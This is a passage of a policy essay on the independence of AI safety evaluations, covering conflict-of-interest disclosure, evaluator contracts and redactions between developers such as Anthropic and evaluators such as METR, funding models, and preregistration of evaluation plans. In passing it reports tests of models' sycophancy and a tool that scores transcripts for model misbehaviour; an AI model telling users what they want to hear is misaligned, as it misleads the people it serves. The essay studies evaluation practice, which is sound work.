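*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 article calling for strong evidence before AI regulation, did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, though no such contract prevented it. Casper and colleagues criticised the omission and named the five. Joelle Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Percy Liang (Together.ai).

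AI regulation could affect all of these companies, so the ties were clearly relevant to an article about when to regulate. The later note about "unlisted affiliations" stated that the article reflected the authors' personal views. Readers can learn from this that the companies had not endorsed the article, but not whether its authors stood to gain from it.

Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden". The five authors are prominent, and anyone who looked up their biographies would have found their company ties. The article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, which companies do not always welcome. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no specific role in these, but they have a position to defend too, since their paper proposes 15 regulatory goals. Still, a legislator's assistant could not be expected to look up seventeen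 people, and one line disclosing each of the five authors' ties would have solved the problem.

### The UN's AI panel

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI to write annual reports on the technology's opportunities and risks. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

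This kind of tie is indirect and, as with METR's donors, it is unclear which way it would bias the panel. Neither the tie nor the acknowledgement shows that the panel got anything wrong. But the UN had promised in its *FAQ* that disclosure would help keep the panel impartial, which raises the question of why there was anything left for a newspaper to expose.

The disclosure rules for the UN's AI panel changed during negotiations. One draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Another United Nations draft required disclosure, both at nomination and throughout a member's service, but no longer mentioned perceived conflicts. The resolution that the General Assembly adopted that August, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists independence among the panel's guiding principles.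 According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the resolution did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

The *FAQ* states that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but not that the public will see what they disclose. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had pointed out this gap in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, eleven weeks before the Byline Times story. The panel's first report named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. It gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from in-kind support, and contained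 no declarations by members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

They also described how other bodies handle the problem. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favoured the European model for the AI panel, plus a committee that could exclude members from particular topics. Their own article is a good example of disclosure, since Dignum reported having served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors added that their site had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders.

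Governments can have interests in the panel's work too. When the General Assembly voted on the appointments, Ukraine's representative objected that the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Ukraine has its own reasons to object to a Russian nominee, but a public declaration would show the nominee's job at the bank.

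### The philosophers' letter and its critics

Philosophy journals are only now debating whether to ask for disclosures at all. In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, were gathering signatures for an open letter calling for every philosophy journal to require authors to disclose interests that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* quotes the letter's list of these interests, which includes jobs, grants, investments, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, past affiliations, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

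O'Connor and Callender explain in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that philosophers never developed conflict-of-interest rules because little private money used to reach them. Technology companies now pay for laboratories, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as seeing "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the last five years. She and Callender had about 170 signatures when they published their post.

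Victor Kumar (2026) argues in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* that philosophy needs disclosure even though the whole argument is on the page for readers to check. Authors choose which questions to raise and which objections to answer at length, and a company can tilt a debate by funding people whose sincere views happen to suit it. The same applies to the many AI safety papers that consist of argument rather than experiment. Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry, supports disclosure but thinks the letter may overreach in three places.

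His first complaint is that the letter is too broad on close personal relationships. One commenter on O'Connor and Callender's post suggested that journals could collect this information without publishing it by default. Some relationships clearly matter, such as Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. A rule that required public disclosure of spouses and partners, and left other relationships to the editor's judgement, would cover cases like that without asking authors to name their friends publicly.

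Kumar also objects to retroactive disclosure, because people who wrote older papers followed the norms of their time. This is fair to them, but readers still rely on those papers. Another commenter proposed a dated public register of each scholar's interests, which would help readers without requiring anyone to revise old work. Finally, Kumar argues that a failure to disclose may deserve only a correction, not a retraction. That seems right in most cases, since a missing line about funding does not make an argument unsound.

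Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, worried about the burden of disclosure and doubted that anyone could reconstruct who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. O'Connor replied that typical policies do cover travel gifts, and Callender recalled the luxury trips that drug companies used to give doctors. The ICMJE form also covers travel, but only from the past 36 months, which makes the task manageable.

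Kumar and Callender disagree about which interests count. Kumar points out that philosophers build careers on finding problems with AI, and that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding, favours research on social justice. He thinks these pressures distort the field more than company money does. Callender answered that a small amount of biased work can still do great damage, as a handful of scientists did by casting doubt on climate change. They could both be right. Disclosing all external funding, which Kumar says the letter also supports, would cover Mellon as well as Google. Career incentives are harder to put on a form because nearly everyone in a field shares them.

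Kumar also fears that disclosure will lead to bans on industry-funded work. Callender told another commenter that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he personally thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco.

### What disclosure does to readers and authors

Most people in these disputes assume that readers will use a disclosure sensibly. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs and randomly varied the trial's rigour and the statement of who had funded it. Of 503 specialists in internal medicine, 269 responded.

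The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones, but they marked down both kinds for company funding. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower when the summary named a company as the funder than when it had no funding statement, and about half as high as when it named the US National Institutes of Health.

If good methods rule out bias, the doctors were disregarding good evidence. But the Cochrane review found an industry bias that the usual checks miss, so it may be reasonable to discount a rigorous trial somewhat, though it is hard to know by how much. Magali Eben, who helped the Academic Society for Competition Law revise its disclosure policy, told Shi, an editor at the economics site ProMarket, that there is no solid measure of this and that journals therefore should not reject papers over their funding.

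Readers also differ in how much they discount papers with potential conflicts. Shi describes a study by Barrios and colleagues, who showed descriptions of such papers to academic experts and members of the American public. The public discounted the papers most, and experts in a paper's own field discounted them least. Specialists may be able to judge the work for themselves, or they may find it hard to believe that a colleague is biased. Eben thought more studies were needed, and said she is more suspicious in her own field because she knows who is likely to have been paid. If the pattern holds in AI safety, disclosures will have the least effect on specialists, who are best placed to act on them.

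Disclosure can also change how the conflicted person behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The volunteers were told about the second arrangement in only some sessions.

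Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators allowed for some of this exaggeration but not enough. Their own estimates averaged about $17 without disclosure and $18 with it, so the warning left them worse off. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply, or because they felt exaggeration was acceptable once the estimators had been warned.

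The coin-jar experiment was very different from a safety evaluation. The advisers were strangers to the estimators and had no reputation to lose, while other experts can scrutinize an evaluator's claims. The advisers also could not turn down the incentive. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) later gave advisers that choice and found that having to disclose a conflict made them more likely to avoid it. This may be the best argument for disclosure, since an evaluator who expects to publish the terms of a contract has a reason to negotiate better ones.

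### Why disclosure is not enough

A disclosure is of limited use even to a perfectly rational reader. Suppose 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass a test. A pass is then three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so a reader who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be 75% confident that it is safe after it passes.

Now suppose that the developer ran the test five times, independently, and would have published the same result, "the model passed", if the model passed at least once. A safe model is almost certain to do so (1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%), but an unsafe model also has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). The ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1, and the reader should be only 55% confident that the model is safe.

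A reader learns from a disclosure statement that the developer wanted a pass and so might have run the test five times to get one. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that it did, the ratio is about 1.7 to 1. That gives too little credit to a developer who ran the test once and too much to one who ran it five times. Like the doctors in Kesselheim's study, the reader discounts good and bad work equally.

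The number of runs and their results would settle the matter. If the model passed all five runs, the evidence favours "safe" by 243 to 1. If it passed one and failed four, the evidence favours "unsafe" by about 800 to 1.

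## Agreeing who pays and who controls publication

An evaluator can publish all five of those results only if its contract with the developer allows it, so the contract matters more than the later disclosure statement. If a sponsor can veto a report, an unfavourable report and its disclosure statement may never appear. A sponsor that can edit the report can influence which findings readers see, and one that can delay it may hold it until a newer model has replaced the one evaluated. The contract can also restrict the disclosure statement, as when OpenAI's terms kept Epoch AI from naming the funder of FrontierMath.

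### The medical editors' stand in 2001

In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, funded a study by Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, comparing it with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent, but her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. In January 1995, facing legal action, she withdrew a paper that *JAMA* had accepted. It did not appear until April 1997.

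In September 2001 the medical journal editors of the ICMJE published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, opposing contracts that denied investigators the right to examine the data independently or to submit a paper without the sponsor's consent. They would not review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Some of the journals planned to have the responsible author sign a statement that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The editors did accept that a sponsor might review a manuscript for a limited time, such as 30 to 60 days, to file for patents.

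Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, read the protocols of 44 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 40 of them the sponsoring company had restricted publication, and in 22 it owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these terms, so readers could not have known about them.

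By 2005, US medical schools were refusing the most blatant forms of sponsor control. For *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, Mello and colleagues surveyed research administrators at 107 of the schools. More than 85% would have rejected a contract that let the sponsor revise the paper or decide whether to publish it. But half would have let the sponsor write the first draft, which may influence a paper nearly as much. The survey can't show how much of the change was due to the editors.

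### What the developers promised and what they asked for

AI developers and evaluators negotiated over the same clauses in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

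The promise met with some scorn, and Gyges (2026) answered the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standard for accountants. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

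On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which included attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluators had no standards for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled system of funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because pooled and government funding, which it thinks would be better, don't exist yet.

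Accenture has another tie to Anthropic. It was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies use the product it is now evaluating. In its favour, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was almost $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about 0.3% of revenue a year. The loss might matter more to the staff of Faculty.

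On 13 October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its sources were two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

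Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after they had publicly endorsed editorial freedom. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic objected to Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large. According to Stan, Reuters had also seen a contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details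 without consent, so at least one template was more generous than the two companies' requests.

Anthropic concedes a good deal in its reply. A right to sign off on a report is a veto, even if a temporary one. New firms have the least reputation to protect them if they object, and Accenture, which had signed up less than a month earlier, seems to be one of them.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

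Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's approach. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

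METR's six researchers got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the cuts and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was removed.

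On paper, these terms meet most of what the medical editors asked for in 2001, but they do not solve the problem of who can end the arrangement, and outsiders cannot repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

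### What happened to the evidence in November

METR's next big report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

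METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories of redaction it had announced three weeks before the November report. METR's access had begun on 12 August, before that announcement, so the report shows what can happen under the older terms and is not a fair test of the newer ones.

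Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate worry, but the study was about what makes Anthropic move faster, so nearly all the best evidence was bound to fall into that category. A person with knowledge of past dealings had told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

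Anthropic had kept to the letter of Amodei's promise, since METR alone decided on the conclusions. But a developer that controls the evidence has little need to control the conclusions as well, because readers cannot check whether the conclusions follow from it. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should have to trust evaluators only not to lie, and should be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

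Still, METR was able to publish some unflattering findings and to disagree with the company. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and METR published that difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

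### The clauses to settle before work starts

Once an evaluator has a worrying result, the developer has a reason to resist publication, and the evaluator has already spent the time and money. Both sides will find it easier to agree on terms before either knows the results.

| Clause | What the developer needs | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A known cost and a promised piece of work | The same fee whatever it finds |
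| Access | Protection against leaks, and tests that fit its release schedule | Named models, tools and dates |
| Unfavourable results | A chance to correct factual errors | Sole control of the conclusions |
| Length of review | Time to look for secrets and fix security holes | A date after which it may publish without a reply |
| Grounds for redaction | Protection for customers and trade secrets | A short, closed list |
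| Notice of cuts | Wording that does not give the secret away | Freedom to say what kind of evidence is missing |
| Equity and rotation | Staff who will not carry secrets to a rival | Enough skilled people, and freedom to compare companies |

The payment clause should set the payment dates as well as the amount. If the last instalment is due when the developer accepts the report, the developer can withhold it to bargain over the wording. It is better to make that instalment due when the evaluator delivers the report.

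Developers run the greatest risk when they give evaluators access, and their fear of leaks is reasonable. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator can reassure a developer by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename.

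The evaluator needs a record of what it asked for and did not get, so that readers can tell whether access was refused or never requested. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, though according to Brinsa the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The contract should give the evaluator the right to publish unfavourable results even if the developer ends the arrangement early. It should also let the developer correct mistakes, provided readers can see what changed. METR handled this well in May 2026, when it judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how far the company's response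 softened the criticism.

The 30 to 60 days that the medical editors tolerated would be too long for most AI findings. A 60-day review would have lasted most of the time that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's latest model. Two or three weeks should be enough for a developer to check a draft for secrets. If the evaluator has found a security hole that the developer needs longer to fix, the evaluator can hold back that detail and publish the rest. A deadline only works if the evaluator may publish when the developer hasn't replied by then.

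The redaction clause takes the most thought to draft, because the two sides have to compare the permitted grounds for redaction with the study's research question. An exception for "training methods" might be harmless in a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice, but it would cover most of a study of how fast a company is progressing. Where an exception covers something the study needs to report, the two sides can agree in advance on a substitute, such as a range instead of an exact figure. Some technical details are legitimately secret, and an auditor who has seen them can vouch for what they show.

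METR has disclosed its redactions in several ways. After its report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in an online comment that METR had cut details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, none of which had affected the conclusions. For its four-company risk report in early 2026, METR put one sentence at the top stating that there were no important redactions beyond those it had marked. The November assessment needed a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The most useful part of that notice is the admission that the missing evidence mattered, because it gives readers a reason to be less confident in the result.

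Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This is harder to apply to former employees of AI companies, who often cannot sell their shares for some time. An evaluation organization with enough staff can follow Apollo Research's rule and keep them off projects involving those companies.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) want assessors to move on from a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must, so that they do not become too comfortable there. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, as the companies suggest, would protect trade secrets but make it hard for one small team to compare developers. A waiting period for the people who saw the most sensitive material would be less restrictive than a ban on the whole organisation.

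Larkfield and Calder AI, the invented evaluator and developer from the specimen disclosure, might agree on this:

> Larkfield alone decides the methods, conclusions and wording of its report, and may publish it whatever the results. Calder has 15 working days after receiving a draft to point out errors and ask for cuts. If Calder has not replied by then, Larkfield may publish. Calder may require cuts only to customer data, legal advice, model architecture and instructions that would help an attacker. Larkfield may state how many cuts Calder required, on which of these grounds, and whether they affected the report's conclusions. It may also list any access that Calder refused. If Calder ends this agreement early, Larkfield may still publish the results of tests it has already run. No part of this agreement is confidential.

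### Who should pay

A major advantage of direct payment by the developer is that the developer has the money. The usual warning against it is Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from the company in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie discuss the case and cite research on financial auditing suggesting that such incentives bias findings towards what managers want. Accenture's business with Anthropic is similar in one respect, because Accenture, the evaluator, also earns money from its client's product in other ways. A fixed fee cannot remove that interest, but a public contract would at least let readers see it.

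METR refuses payment, but it still depends on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator working without any agreement is largely limited to models that are already public.

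An evaluator that turns down fees has to find donors instead, and donations can run short. Barnes wrote that METR needed to hire to grow, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay. METR later decided to refuse donations from those companies' employees, which makes it more independent but leaves it with fewer potential donors.

Governments already pay for some of this work. Britain funds AISI, which METR counts among its supporters. Public money does not depend on pleasing a developer, but governments want their own AI industries to succeed, and a minister can cut a budget just as a company can decline to renew a contract. Government funding does not guarantee access to models either, since AISI gets early access by agreement with the developers.

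Koivula and Tlaie proposed that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors instead of the companies doing so. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

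This is the most promising of the arrangements, because no single company could reward or punish an evaluator. The sums now look small, since Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity, four times the top of that range. The companies would also still supply all the money, and they might all prefer lenient assessors even though they compete with one another. The proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to get the fund started. A fund that only pays evaluators would leave each of them to negotiate access and publication rights alone. It would do more good if it paid only for assessments done under a standard contract with no veto, which every contributing company had to accept.

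### Grants and handing over the tools

Developers have also tried to make results more independent of themselves without hiring an evaluator. In 2026 OpenAI funded grants for outside research on teenagers, a group whose use of chatbots has led to lawsuits and political pressure. A grant can leave researchers freer than a contract for a particular test, since they can propose their own question and need not deliver a report to the company. Their freedom still depends on the clauses discussed above. Readers of these studies should check who selected the topics and projects, whether OpenAI saw the paper before publication, and whether the researchers relied on the company for records of what teenagers typed.

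In 2026, Anthropic instead handed control of its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, an outside organisation. Petri, which Anthropic had released as open-source software in October 2025, uses one AI model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Because Petri can compare Claude with competing models, Anthropic had a stake in what counted as misbehaviour.

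The transfer should reduce suspicion that Anthropic has adjusted the scoring in Claude's favour. It has less effect on Anthropic's own reports, since the company can still decide which unreleased models to test with Petri, how many times to run it and which scores to publish. Outsiders could run Petri on public models before the transfer. To check one of Anthropic's published scores, they still need the version, scenarios and settings the company used.

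## Writing a plan before a safety evaluation is run

Even an outside evaluator with an excellent contract can repeat a test and publish only the scores it prefers. Preregistration limits this because readers can compare the plan with the published results. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005, so there is some evidence of its effects.

### What registration did in medicine

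*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Among the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier 30.

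Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In the later group, 12 of the 25 trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose whichever measure came out best, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the old rate.

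Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons do not explain it, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Nor does a loss of company support, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore did not claim that registration caused the drop.

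The dates are another reason for caution, because funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the researchers could not have registered there before they started. Registering partway through may still have committed them to a main outcome before they knew the results, but this is a weaker commitment than a plan written before the first patient enrols.

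Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing trials of similar treatments with each other. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, with odds ratios about 19% more favourable to the treatment, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

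A plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. The trials' authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. The reporting guidelines that the journals were listed as endorsing allow such changes if authors declare them, but the authors declared only about one in seven of all the outcomes they added.

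Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its plan, a comparison that had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to allow changes to a plan, but Goldacre and colleagues only wanted authors to declare them. They had added two outcomes to their own study after it ended, and said so in the paper.

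Some researchers still register trials late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examines 362 trials in digestive and liver medicine published between 2017 and 2021. It finds that researchers had registered 86% of them, but a fifth of those only after the trial had begun.

### The choices in a model evaluation

An AI evaluator has even more choices than a drug company. Vaccaro lists 31 kinds, from the model to the statistical test. Some are specific to AI, such as the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), the tools the model can use and how long it may work on each task. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the term in its title for cases where such choices lead to a false conclusion. It warns that even rephrasing a prompt or slightly adjusting the temperature can cause this.

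The scoring method can matter as much as the prompt. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored runs of six models on four safety tests, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that split up a model's tasks or give it tools. Gringras used another AI model to judge whether each model had refused a request. Searching the answers for keywords would have been simpler, but it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

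Question format mattered too. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the models gave non-sycophantic answers 34% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice and 53% when they were open-ended. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open-ended ones. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tried both formats could pick the more convenient number.

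Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows how these choices multiply. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the irrelevant number and the truth, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for discarding outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version she calculated an index, where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the models' answers moved away from the irrelevant number, to above 1.

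A researcher could select from these results and truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring. The finding would sound robust, although most of the other versions would have given a different result. Some of the spread is probably real, because models and questions differ, but there are 54 versions even for one model and one question. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration of the problem rather than a measurement of anchoring.

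### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro's answer is a template for registered plans. The table below adapts it to a safety evaluation.

| Item | What to write down | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and the dates of access | Switching versions after a bad result |
| Prompts | The full text, including any system prompt and examples | Rewording until the answer changes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seeds and similar settings | Adjusting the randomness to suit |
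| Computing budget | Limits on text, time and tool calls | Giving one model more room to think |
| Retries | When a run may be repeated, and how often | Repeating only the unwelcome runs |
| Refusals and garbled answers | Whether to exclude them, retry them or count them, and as what | Choosing the treatment that helps |
| Grader | The grading model's version and prompt, and how to settle disagreements | Changing judges |
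| Main outcome | One measure, and how to combine the runs | Featuring the best of several measures |
| Decision rule | The result that would support each conclusion | Moving the pass mark |
| Piloting history | The prompts and models already tried, and what they showed | Passing off a known result as a prediction |
| Later stages | Any planned changes, with the result that would trigger each | Redesigning the test midway |

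*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a simple safeguard against unannounced changes to a model. After every request, the researchers' software compared the model version that had answered with the one in the plan, and stopped the experiment if they differed. This check could have helped Gringras, who had to discard 2,000 records because an older Gemini model had answered in place of the intended one.

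The piloting history depends most on the researchers' honesty. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is normal, but readers should know about it, since the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected result. Vaccaro also asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Researchers could lie about either the piloting or the data collection, which is one reason some economists doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar to repeat. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by having researchers plan tests of models that do not exist yet.

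Some studies have to adapt as they go, and the template allows this if the researchers write the rules beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, the researchers give it more context, and if it gets more than 90% right, they move to a reserve set of harder questions. A safety evaluator could use the same approach to adjust the difficulty of a hacking exercise.

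*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, calls for a public plan even earlier, before anyone builds the test. Such a plan would also show whether the test's developers dropped tasks after seeing how models performed on them. It is a good idea for a test that many people will use, but probably too much to ask of someone running an existing test.

### Ten wordings of one prompt

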